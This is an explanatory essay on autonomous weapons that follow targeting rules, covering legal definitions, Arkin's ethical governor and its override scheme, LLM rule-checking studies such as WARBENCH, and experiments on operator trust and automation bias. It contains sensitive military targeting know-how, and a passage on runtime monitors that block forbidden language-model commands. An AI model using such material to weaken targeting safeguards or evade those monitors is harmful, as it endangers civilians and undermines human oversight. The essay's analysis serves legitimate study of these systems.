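# Trust and moral responsibility in autonomous weapons that follow targeting rules

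## What is an autonomous weapon that follows targeting rules, and what does it mean to trust one?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some are old and simple, like a mine that explodes when a vehicle passes over it. Others have sensors and software and can search an area for hours. The more complex kinds can also have targeting rules, which are conditions based on the law of war and military orders that determine when the weapon may fire. The weapon's restraint consists in not firing when these rules forbid an attack.

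Designers build restraint into these weapons to protect people whom nobody may lawfully attack, but knowing about that restraint may change how people use them. The operator activates the weapon, supervises it or approves its attacks. The commander decides whether, where and under which rules to use it. An operator who expects the weapon to hold back from an unlawful attack might fire sooner, check the target less carefully, or feel less responsible for the result. Whether operators really do this is hard to establish, because most experiments so far have tested whether people trust a machine's advice or its identification of targets, such as when software labels a truck as hostile. That is different from trusting a weapon to hold its fire after being told to attack.

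### What counts as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American use of these weapons, defines them in much the same way, as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes how they work. A person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. If they match, the weapon strikes. So the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.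 Such weapons don't need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon's directive does not cover them.

In public argument, two other things are often called autonomous weapons. One is the remotely operated drone, which a person steers from elsewhere. That person may make every decision about targets and force, as the broadcaster A News explained in a report on the November 2026 treaty talks in Geneva. The other is the targeting decision-support system, which is software that identifies or recommends targets and leaves the attack to a person. Such a system does not fire weapons, so it cannot withhold fire, but it can do a great deal of harm if its recommendations are bad and people follow them.

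The boundaries are less clear in practice. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then selected the object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. If that account is right, humans directed the drone for most of its flight, and it was autonomous at the end.

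Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what it means to "select" a target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer obvious that a person selected those tanks.

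A definition can classify a weapon by what it could do or by how a military uses it. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on wording that covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating them. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari points out that if "capable" is read literally, even a sensor in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed data into an attack. For questions about trust, how the weapon is used matters more than what it could do, because its use determines what the operator still has to do.

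### Three roles for the operator

An operator can approve each attack, an arrangement that military writers describe as having a human "in the loop". Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself. Just Security reports that, according to Anduril's chief executive in 2023, an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort each time. The drone could plausibly operate as an autonomous weapon, but requiring the operator's approval makes it semi-autonomous.

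An operator can instead supervise the weapon and veto its attacks. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, fast-firing defences against incoming missiles, which find and shoot at their targets without waiting for permission. A person watches and, as the ICRC notes, can cancel or suspend the attack. This arrangement is called having a human "on the loop". Unlike with the Altius, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

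The remaining option is to activate the weapon and leave. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a drone that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys the ones it finds, without anyone approving each attack.

The role of a weapon's restraint depends on how the operator is involved. Where the operator approves every attack, a weapon that can still withhold fire after approval provides a second check on the operator's decision. A weapon in this mode is not strictly an autonomous weapon, but the same machine may be able to switch modes, and the temptation to rely on its second check is clearest here. Under supervision, the weapon first applies its rules to sort the targets, and the operator can then veto an attack. Once the operator has left, the rules are the only check between activation and the strike.

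### The rules it should respect

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, sets three requirements that matter most here.

Distinction means that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a combatant who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight gains it. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship nearly always qualifies. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed qualifies only while they are using it. When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that an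 object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

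The duty to take precautions concerns how people plan and carry out an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people, as the ICRC insists. It argues that because the weapon determines the time and target of each strike, its users must judge at activation whether every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. So it is a little misleading to describe a weapon as obeying the law, but engineers and commanders can turn some part of a legal duty into conditions that sensors can test. This may work well for a type of warship or radar, but the ICRC thinks it hardly works at all for people. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may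 be hard for a sensor to distinguish from one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

The U.S. Department of Defense is more willing to rely on limits that people set beforehand. Its directive requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will keep to the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend, and will end the engagement or seek further input from the operator if it cannot. This is in effect a requirement of restraint. The directive also says, sensibly, that minimising failures does not mean cutting risk to the lowest possible level by never attacking anything. Militaries want weapons that will attack, and any setting of the rules trades some wrongful attacks against some missed ones.

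Rules of engagement are a military authority's directions on when and how its forces may use force. They apply in addition to the law, and can be narrower than the law but never wider. In air defence, commanders also issue short orders that set how freely crews may fire. "Weapons free" permits fire at anything the crew has not positively identified as friendly, while "weapons tight" permits fire only at targets the crew has positively identified as hostile. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a permitted target only under weapons free. Neither order suspends the law, and an airliner is still a civilian object under weapons free. A weapon with the order among its targeting rules will hold fire far more often under weapons tight, so an operator who trusts the weapon to hold fire is partly trusting whoever chose the order.

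### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the operator's expectation that the weapon will do what it should when the operator cannot check. Reliance means acting on the machine's output, with or without that expectation. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away may rely on the close-in gun despite grave doubts about it, because no human could aim in time. If an experiment records only what people did, it measures their reliance, and researchers can only guess at their trust.

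Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the weapon performs in the current conditions. Overtrust is more trust than that performance warrants. An operator whose trust was calibrated over open desert may overtrust the same weapon in a town, where it may perform worse. Automation bias is a related, more general failing in which people follow a machine's output against their own evidence, or miss something because the machine did not flag it.

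A weapon's overall success rate can hide how often it fails to withhold fire. In an invented trial, a weapon meets 1,000 enemy tanks and 10 ambulances, and attacks 990 of the tanks and 5 of the ambulances. It has done the right thing 995 times out of 1,010, or about 98.5 per cent, and an operator who reads that figure may trust it a great deal. Yet it attacked half the ambulances it should have spared. Trust in its restraint should depend on how it treats ambulances, but a test designer with a limited budget might include too few of them.

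The word "trust" also covers different attitudes. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) discusses work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust. They found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. People mostly expect machines to merit performance trust, and expect each other to merit both kinds. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without fail, but never takes account of nearby civilians. It deserves performance trust but no moral trust. A system that strikes less dependably because its safeguards keep stopping it might deserve moral trust but not performance trust.

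Wood leans towards the view that trusting a weapon's restraint involves the moral kind of trust. If an opaque system always held back when targets were unclear or civilian harm looked high, he thinks we might reasonably judge it ethical, though he admits that applying the word to a machine is somewhat awkward. That awkwardness seems to me a reason to divide the question of which kind of trust is involved.

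An operator who trusts a weapon's restraint has a moral expectation, that it will spare people it ought to spare. The only grounds for that expectation are the weapon's performance, meaning how often it has withheld fire when it should have in similar conditions. A machine has no sincerity to assess, but on Wood's own account the people who field it do, and their safeguards can show that they take the law seriously. Trusting restraint therefore combines performance trust in the weapon with moral trust in those who wrote and set its rules. Operators may well confuse the two. Someone who has watched a weapon break off several bad attacks could come to credit it with something like a conscience, and so expect restraint even in situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

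There are also three kinds of responsibility to distinguish. A person is morally responsible for a harm if they can fairly be blamed for it, given what they did, knew and could have done. They are legally liable if a court or tribunal may punish them or make them pay, which depends on the offence and the proof. Felt responsibility is how responsible an operator says or shows they feel. These can differ. A careful operator may feel terrible guilt over an accident that no one could have foreseen, while a careless one may feel nothing and escape prosecution for lack of evidence. A finding that operators feel less responsible when a weapon has restraint would therefore not settle whether they are less responsible.

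### An imagined engagement

In a hypothetical case, an operator is watching a road on the edge of a contested town at dusk while an armed drone circles overhead. The drone needs the operator's approval for each attack, and the order is "weapons tight", which allows attacks only on targets identified as hostile. The drone's software marks a flatbed truck with long tubes on the back as a possible rocket launcher. The tubes could be launch rails or irrigation pipe. The truck will be among the houses in forty seconds.

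With an ordinary missile, the operator would let the truck go. But this drone runs a last check on its way to the target, and in training the operator has seen it break off attacks on ambulances and a school bus. The operator approves the attack, expecting the drone to call it off if the truck is civilian.

The operator doubted the machine's identification, which was only "possible", and approved the attack because they expected the drone to hold back if the target was not hostile. But suppose the drone's last check covers only medical markings, buses and people on foot near the point of impact. A farmer's truck loaded with pipe matches none of these. The software has one more rule, which implements weapons tight by requiring a positive identification as hostile before the drone may attack, but it counts the operator's approval as that identification. The drone attacks the truck because the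 data contain no record of the doubt that the operator left for it to resolve.

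## How can a weapon be made to hold its fire, and what do its rules leave out?

The drone in that example attacked the truck because its software counted the operator's approval as an identification. A designer could keep approval and identification separate. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out one way to do so in a project he proposed to the U.S. Army in 2006. The Army gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The project produced the "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against a set of rules before a robot carries it out and blocks any that fail.

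### Inside the ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a governor named after James Watt's, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The robot's governor sits between the software that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the chosen action involves lethal force, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a permissible one, which may mean doing nothing.

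The weapon's rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and describe attacks the weapon must never make. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and describe targets the mission requires it to attack. The software stores each rule as a short record containing its origin, a plain-English description and a logical form that a computer can test. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which means it applies when the weapon has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

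Translating even this simple rule into logic changed it. The description forbids attacks on the cultural property itself, but the logical form forbids attacks on anything near it, and somebody still has to decide what distance counts as near. The coded rule came out stricter than the written one in this case, but another could easily come out looser.

To test its rules, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It repeats this every time the control software proposes an action. Then it goes through four checks:

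1. Has the weapon identified the target with enough certainty? The sensors give each identification a score, and the mission sets the minimum. Below that, the weapon holds fire and may move to get a better look.
2. Does any prohibition apply? A single one blocks the attack.
3. Does any obligation apply? There must be at least one, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the weapon holds fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
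4. Can the weapon attack without too much harm to civilians?

The weapon can attack only when it has an obligation to, so every attack requires a human order. But the order doesn't replace identifying the target, so under this design the operator's approval could not have made the truck count as hostile.

The prototype's check on civilian harm starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It evaluates each position from which that weapon could destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and uses the weapon's blast radius to estimate casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it holds fire.

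How much collateral damage is too much depends on how important the target is. Arkin's group rated military necessity from 1 to 5. The prototype accepted no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The group invented these values for the demonstration, and a real military could choose others. But with any table like this, the result depends heavily on who rates the target. In the prototype, a planner who entered a 5 removed the upper limit on civilian harm, though the software would still look for the least harmful way to attack.

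### Overriding it

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a scheme in which a person can overrule the governor in either direction. One operator can stop a permitted attack immediately, without giving reasons. Releasing a blocked attack takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who must each authorise it separately. The system shows the operator every rule the attack would break, and the operator must tick each one off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to release blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

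In their logic, an override reverses the governor's decision, whether that was to fire or not to fire. Taken literally, this is dangerous, because if an operator presses stop and the governor then decides on its own not to fire, the override would reverse that decision and release the weapon. The two-person requirement should prevent this, but only if the software treats "stop" and "permit" as separate commands.

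### What the tests showed

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario loosely follows an event reported in 2006, when the U.S. military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

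In another scenario, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would hit the convoy and spare both buildings. The people in the taxi might still die, but the table allowed that much harm, so the governor permitted the attack.

These tests show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. In both scenarios the simulated aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin and colleagues admit that the technology of the time could not identify targets this reliably in most situations, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. The tests also could not show whether operators would trust the governor too much, because no operators took part.

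The same group designed a second component for when the weapon underestimates harm. After each attack, the weapon compares the civilian harm it predicted with the harm that it or troops on the ground observe. If the harm was worse than predicted, the software raises a number called "guilt", though the group stresses that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, until people have reviewed the mission. In a simulated patrol, the number rose after a bomb killed two civilians when the aircraft's software had predicted no civilian harm. This is a sensible way to limit repeated mistakes, but it doesn't protect the first victims. The number also rises more slowly on missions of high military necessity, when commanders may be most tempted to accept civilian deaths.

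In a paper for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin argued that a robot could hold its fire where a soldier might not, because it does not have to protect itself when it is unsure of a target. He thought battlefield use of such ethical software was probably a decade or two away. He told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design.

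### Simpler restraints

Real weapons mostly depend on cruder limits. The target profile is one such limit, because a weapon that responds only to radar signals will not target a school bus. But it will still strike a radar that has a school bus parked beside it, because it does not respond to the bus.

Geographic limits confine attacks to an area or keep the machine out of one. In his UNODA paper, Arkin describes work at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School on an undersea vehicle that completed its search while staying out of forbidden regions. Time limits date back at least to 1907, when the Hague Convention on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. A time limit shortens the period for which the commander's judgement has to stay correct, but it doesn't make the weapon better at recognising targets.

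A no-strike list is a register of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. Planners check targets against it, and software can check a weapon's aim point the same way. The list is only as accurate as its last update, and it won't include a barn where a family took shelter last night.

Identification friend-or-foe systems send a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply. That reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because it could also be an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. A weapon that holds fire only when it receives the reply therefore protects its own side much better than it protects civilians.

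Such limits have worked tolerably well partly because of where militaries use the weapons. The ICRC observes that autonomous weapons already in use attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. It warns that militaries are loosening these limits on targets and places. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the U.S. Army War College, accepts some general limits on targets and situations, but wants the staff planning each operation to set most restrictions with a checklist, because sweeping rules would make the weapons less useful. Planners could then fit the rules to the place, but the weapon's restraint would depend on how carefully a busy staff completed the checklist.

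### Newer attempts to encode the rules

Much of the recent research is about language models that plan or advise, rather than weapons that fire. But researchers still face Arkin's problem of turning written rules into something software can check.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. The model must not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. If noncombatants might be present, it can only observe and report. Unlike Arkin's scheme, this one lets no operator override the rules. The rules are stricter than the law in places, but no sensor measures intent. A camera can record a car speeding up towards the barrier, but whether the driver is attacking or has lost the brakes is a guess.

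Another approach checks the model's output without changing the model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes separate programs that block a forbidden action at the point where the model's output would become a command. These programs resemble Arkin's governor. The paper also describes "behavioral contracts", which set a minimum probability that a system will comply, because a system whose outputs vary by chance cannot guarantee that it will always comply. Using such a contract for a weapon would mean deciding in advance how often the weapon may break a rule.

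Rules about place can be awkward too, as Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found in their work on software for defence staff, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. They split each written rule into parts, including one about space and one about time, and check these separately. They show that rules about time cannot in general replace rules about space, because one thing may be inside another that is inside a third, and this can change while the system runs. For example, a crate might be in a lorry that has just driven into a protected compound.

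Models can also judge attacks without a separate rule-checker. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested how well language models' military decisions complied with the law of war across 136 scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored only 31.0 per cent, which matters for weapons that have to carry their own computers. How often a model refused requests did not predict how well it complied, so a model that often refuses may still choose unlawful attacks. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent.

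### What the rules handle badly

Under Arkin's governor, a weapon should hold fire and alert friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target it has already identified surrenders or is wounded. The difficulty is recognising surrender or injury, and wounds are at least as hard to judge as raised hands. A wounded man dragging himself across a road might be heading for cover or for his rifle, and the two may look the same from the air until he gets there.

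A rule can still help when someone has already recognised that a target is wounded. Arkin's group based one scenario on video of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men planting a bomb, killed two, and were then told to kill the third, who was wounded. A rule that blocked the last shot might have saved him, even without a better sensor.

Civilians who resemble fighters are an even harder case. In many places farmers carry rifles, and people dig beside roads for ordinary reasons. American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen targeted people based on patterns of behaviour or appearance, without establishing who they were. According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, these strikes sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. The magazine warns that AI trained on those campaigns could repeat the mistake. It also claims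 that targeting AI already confuses such civilians with fighters. That claim would need evidence about particular systems, but the mechanism is plausible. If the people who labelled the training data counted such men as fighters, the software would learn to do the same, and a test using the same labels would count its errors as correct.

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) think that software may soon be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but that recognising when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities could remain quite difficult. Unlike an aircraft's type, which stays the same during a flight, a civilian's participation depends on what they are doing and why, and can change within minutes.

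A lawful target can also become unlawful to attack, for example when soldiers return a borrowed lorry to its owner or families move into an abandoned barracks. Zurek and his colleagues would have the weapon repeat its legal tests up to the moment of attack and stop if the result changes. Arkin's governor also keeps rechecking. But a weapon that rechecks only the building's shape and location will get the same result after the families arrive. News from outside may not reach it in time either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

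Even perfect sensors would not solve the problem of proportionality, because there is no agreed unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. As Zurek and colleagues explain, a human commander does not have to put either into numbers. The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker could have made the same judgement, and reasonable commanders may disagree about bombing a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting. Software, however, needs numbers for both the harm and the advantage, and a maximum ratio between them.

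Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike would kill four civilians and a staff officer scores its military advantage at 8 points. That is 0.5 deaths per point, so a weapon with a limit of 0.4 holds fire. If another, equally reasonable officer scores the same strike at 12, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the weapon attacks.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models' targeting decisions, takes its thresholds from "non-combatant casualty value", a U.S. military concept that sets a level of acceptable civilian harm. This gives the test a clear standard, but it is one military's policy. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated an hour of planning for an operation to suppress air defences without firing on them, at the risk of cutting off civilians' fibre connections. The balance between advantage and harm looked lawful at first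 but broke down under high uncertainty, partly because the modellers had tied military advantage to authority, which made the advantage fall below zero. Defining advantage differently might have changed the result.

Finding the least harmful way to attack a given target is an easier part of the task. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, so software can do this without deciding how many lives a military advantage is worth. Arkin's prototype does it when comparing positions for releasing a weapon. It needs the contested numbers only to decide whether the least harmful attack is still too harmful. In the model of Zurek and his colleagues, a commander can leave the search to the weapon and keep that decision.

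### Following the rule and still killing civilians

A weapon can follow its targeting rules every time and still kill many civilians, even when nobody has approved any civilian deaths. In a hypothetical example, a weapon observes 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lawful targets. Its sensor recognises 95 per cent of the lawful targets and mistakes 2 per cent of everyone else for targets. Its rule is "fire only at recognised targets".

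| | Lawful targets | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 20 | 980 |
| Recognised as targets | 19 | about 20 |
| Not recognised as targets | 1 | about 960 |

Suppose a weapon's sensor scans 1,000 people, 20 of whom are lawful targets. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the targets, which is 19 people, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980, which is about 20. So about half the people it flags are not lawful targets. If the weapon fires at everyone it flags, it follows its rule perfectly, because the rule depends on what the sensor reports and not, as the law does, on who the person is.

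The result depends on the mix of people as much as on the sensor. If 500 of the 1,000 were lawful targets, the same sensor would flag 475 of them and 10 others, so about 2 per cent of those flagged would be mistakes. This is one way calibrated trust in the desert can become overtrust in a town. For 95 per cent of the people flagged in the original crowd to be lawful targets, the sensor would have to mistake only about one in a thousand of the others for a target, a twentieth of its current error rate.

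Other safeguards could prevent some of the deaths. A no-strike list might exclude some of the civilians, and an operator might notice others. But a second look helps only if it can correct the first, and a shovel misidentified as a rifle may be misidentified again. An operator watching the weapon would also see it spare about 960 of the 980 people it should spare, and might reasonably think it very restrained.

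## Does trust in a weapon's restraint make operators engage sooner?

In theory, trust in a weapon's restraint should make operators engage sooner. An operator who has watched a weapon spare hundreds of people may reasonably approve its next attack on weaker evidence, and signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much weaker. The closest experiments don't settle whether operators do engage sooner, because they tested machines that give advice and none that can withhold fire.

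### How much evidence is enough

The operator watching the flatbed truck could mistakenly approve an attack on a farmer or let a rocket launcher get away. The strength of the evidence for a launcher is how many times more often launchers look like this than farm trucks do. If launchers carry long tubes like these ten times as often as farm trucks do, the tubes are 10 to 1 evidence for a launcher.

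The operator should approve the attack when the expected cost of approving is lower than the expected cost of holding fire. That is the case when the evidence is stronger than this threshold:

threshold = (prior odds that the truck is civilian) × (cost of a wrongful attack ÷ cost of a missed launcher)

The prior odds are the odds before the operator looks at the truck. An operator should therefore want more evidence in a town, where most trucks are civilian, and less if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks.

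Now suppose the operator believes that the weapon will block a share *c* of wrongful attacks. Only 1 − *c* of their wrongful approvals will end in an attack, so the expected cost of a wrongful approval shrinks by that factor, and so does the threshold:

threshold with restraint = threshold × (1 − *c*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a truck is equally likely to be a launcher or a farm truck, and that the operator thinks a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed launcher. If the weapon has no restraint, the operator needs evidence that favours a launcher by 10 to 1. If the operator believes the weapon blocks 90 per cent of wrongful attacks, 1 to 1 is enough, so the evidence needn't favour a launcher at all. If the weapon actually blocks only half, the operator should have required 5 to 1.

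A lower threshold also saves time. If each look at the truck doubled the odds that it was a launcher, the operator would need four looks to pass 10 to 1, three to pass 5 to 1 and only one to pass 1 to 1. (Real looks are less obliging, and some would point to irrigation pipe.)

Small differences in trust matter most when trust is already high. An operator who believed the weapon blocked 99 per cent of wrongful attacks would have a threshold of 1 to 10 and approve the attack even if the picture fairly strongly suggested a farm truck. Operators can hardly learn the difference between 90 and 99 per cent in training. A weapon that blocks 90 per cent of wrongful attacks has about a one in three chance of blocking ten out of ten, and a trainee who saw that happen might easily conclude that it never fails.

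An operator can lower their threshold without being careless. If the weapon really does block 90 per cent of wrongful attacks, keeping the threshold at 10 to 1 lets launchers escape while preventing little harm that the weapon would not have prevented anyway. The law leaves less room for this reasoning, though, because the duty to verify the target still applies.

The simple formula probably overstates how far the threshold should fall, because weapons also block some lawful attacks. If the weapon blocks a share *b* of those, approving an attack on a real launcher achieves less, and the factor becomes (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *b*). A weapon that blocked 90 per cent of lawful and unlawful attacks alike would give the operator no reason to lower the threshold, because the factor would be 1.

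The share *c* also has to apply to the cases the operator gets wrong, which may involve trucks loaded with pipe rather than the ambulances used in a trial.

Finally, a wrongful approval may do some harm even if the weapon calls off the attack. The operator might feel ashamed of having approved an attack on a farmer, or worry about their record. Suppose that 2 of the 10 units of harm come from the approval itself and 8 from the deaths. With *c* at 0.9, the harm falls to 2.8 and the threshold to 2.8 to 1, which is much lower than before but well above even odds.

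### Three ways to be faster

An operator can engage sooner without trusting the weapon's restraint. The weapon may deliver information faster. The operator may check less because they trust its identification of a truck as a launcher. Or the operator may require less certainty, and approve the attack while still doubting that the truck is a launcher.

The military case for speed is serious because a launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and the people it hits next may be civilians. That case rests mainly on faster information. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting decision-support system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information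 to senior commanders in minutes that used to take hours or days.

None of that requires anyone to accept weaker evidence. If software finds the truck thirty seconds earlier, the operator can look at the tubes for that much longer. But a unit under pressure may spend the time on the next target instead. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study by the British think tank RUSI of how targeting might work in a near-future war between British and Russian forces, treats shorter decision times and automation as sources of friction. An enemy who is also speeding up makes waiting more dangerous, which lowers the threshold for engaging even for an operator who doesn't trust the weapon's restraint.

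Operators can approve attacks quickly either because they check less or because they need less certainty before approving. An experimenter can separate the two by asking how sure an operator is that, for example, a truck is a launcher. An operator who has accepted the machine's identification will say they are fairly sure, while one relying on the weapon's restraint will admit that they aren't and say that the weapon will hold fire if the truck isn't a launcher. Press reports claimed that reviewers in Gaza spent only seconds on each target, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. The reports concern software that recommends targets, so even if true they would suggest less checking rather than trust that a weapon will hold fire.

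The pattern of mistakes also helps distinguish the reasons operators might engage sooner. If they get information faster, they should decide sooner without making more wrongful approvals. If they check less, they will repeat the machine's errors. If they have a lower threshold for attacking, they will approve more attacks on both lawful targets and civilians, even if the machine has made no new errors.

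### Cadets at a simulated radar screen

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Each cadet saw a simulated radar screen with a grid of 2,500 squares. A hundred grey squares each stood for ten allied soldiers, and in two out of three trials a white square stood for an enemy. The cadet had 15 seconds to attack or hold fire, and then had to confirm or change the choice.

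Holding fire when an enemy was present led to five allied deaths. Attacking killed the enemy but could also kill nearby allies. The probability of this was 50 per cent if they were right beside the enemy, falling to 10 per cent at five squares away.

Every cadet worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, they could click on the enemy to outline the danger area. At the middle level, they also saw a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest level, a yes-or-no recommendation replaced the scale. The software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses, but nobody told the cadets how it calculated this.

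| | Share of trials with an attack | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy present, allies at risk | 54% | 4.6 seconds |
| Enemy present, no allies at risk | 99% | 2.3 seconds |
| No enemy | 1% | 2.8 seconds |

The cadets clearly hesitated when allies were at risk. But the level of help made no significant difference to how often they attacked (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold) or, overall, to how quickly they responded (p = 0.49). Help affected response times only when there was no enemy, and Salatino and colleagues report that in those cases cadets responded faster with the most help.

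With 31 cadets, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attacks. The overall attack rate was also a poor measure of any such effect. The trials with allies at risk used 15 combinations of numbers and probabilities. Multiplying these gives lower expected losses from attacking in seven combinations, lower expected losses from holding fire in seven, and a tie in one. With ten allies at 40 per cent risk, for example, attacking would cause four expected deaths and holding fire five. The recommendation therefore pushed cadets towards attacking about as often as away from it, and these effects would largely cancel out in the average.

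The recommendation had some influence. Across all trials, cadets chose the option with lower expected losses 95.8 per cent of the time with a recommendation, 92.6 per cent with the risk scale, and 94.1 per cent with the least help. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The cadets also said they felt less responsible when they had more help. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the least help to 59 with a recommendation. Salatino and colleagues had expected a weaker sense of responsibility to lead to more attacks, but found no increase.

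This experiment tested trust in advice and left out most of what makes restraint matter. The white square was always an enemy, so cadets never had to consider whether the target was a civilian. The machine also could not stop an attack once a cadet had confirmed it. Cadets therefore had no opportunity to show whether they trusted a weapon's restraint.

### When the machine is wrong

In the Belgian experiment, the recommendation was never worse than the alternative, so researchers could not tell cadets who followed it blindly from those who had done the arithmetic. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, used software that made errors. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some of the software only organised the information, and some recommended what to do.

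Reliable software made people decide faster. When the software was wrong, people made worse decisions, and in the more reliable of two settings, its errors harmed decisions more when it gave recommendations than when it organised information. Salatino and colleagues conclude from this line of research that more automation helps when its recommendations are correct but does more damage when they are wrong.

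Rovira and her colleagues' results seem to reflect less checking, since people have little reason to work through the information behind the software's answer when it is usually right. But participants had to choose between attacks and had no option to spare a possible civilian, so the results can't show whether anyone became more willing to fire on weak evidence.

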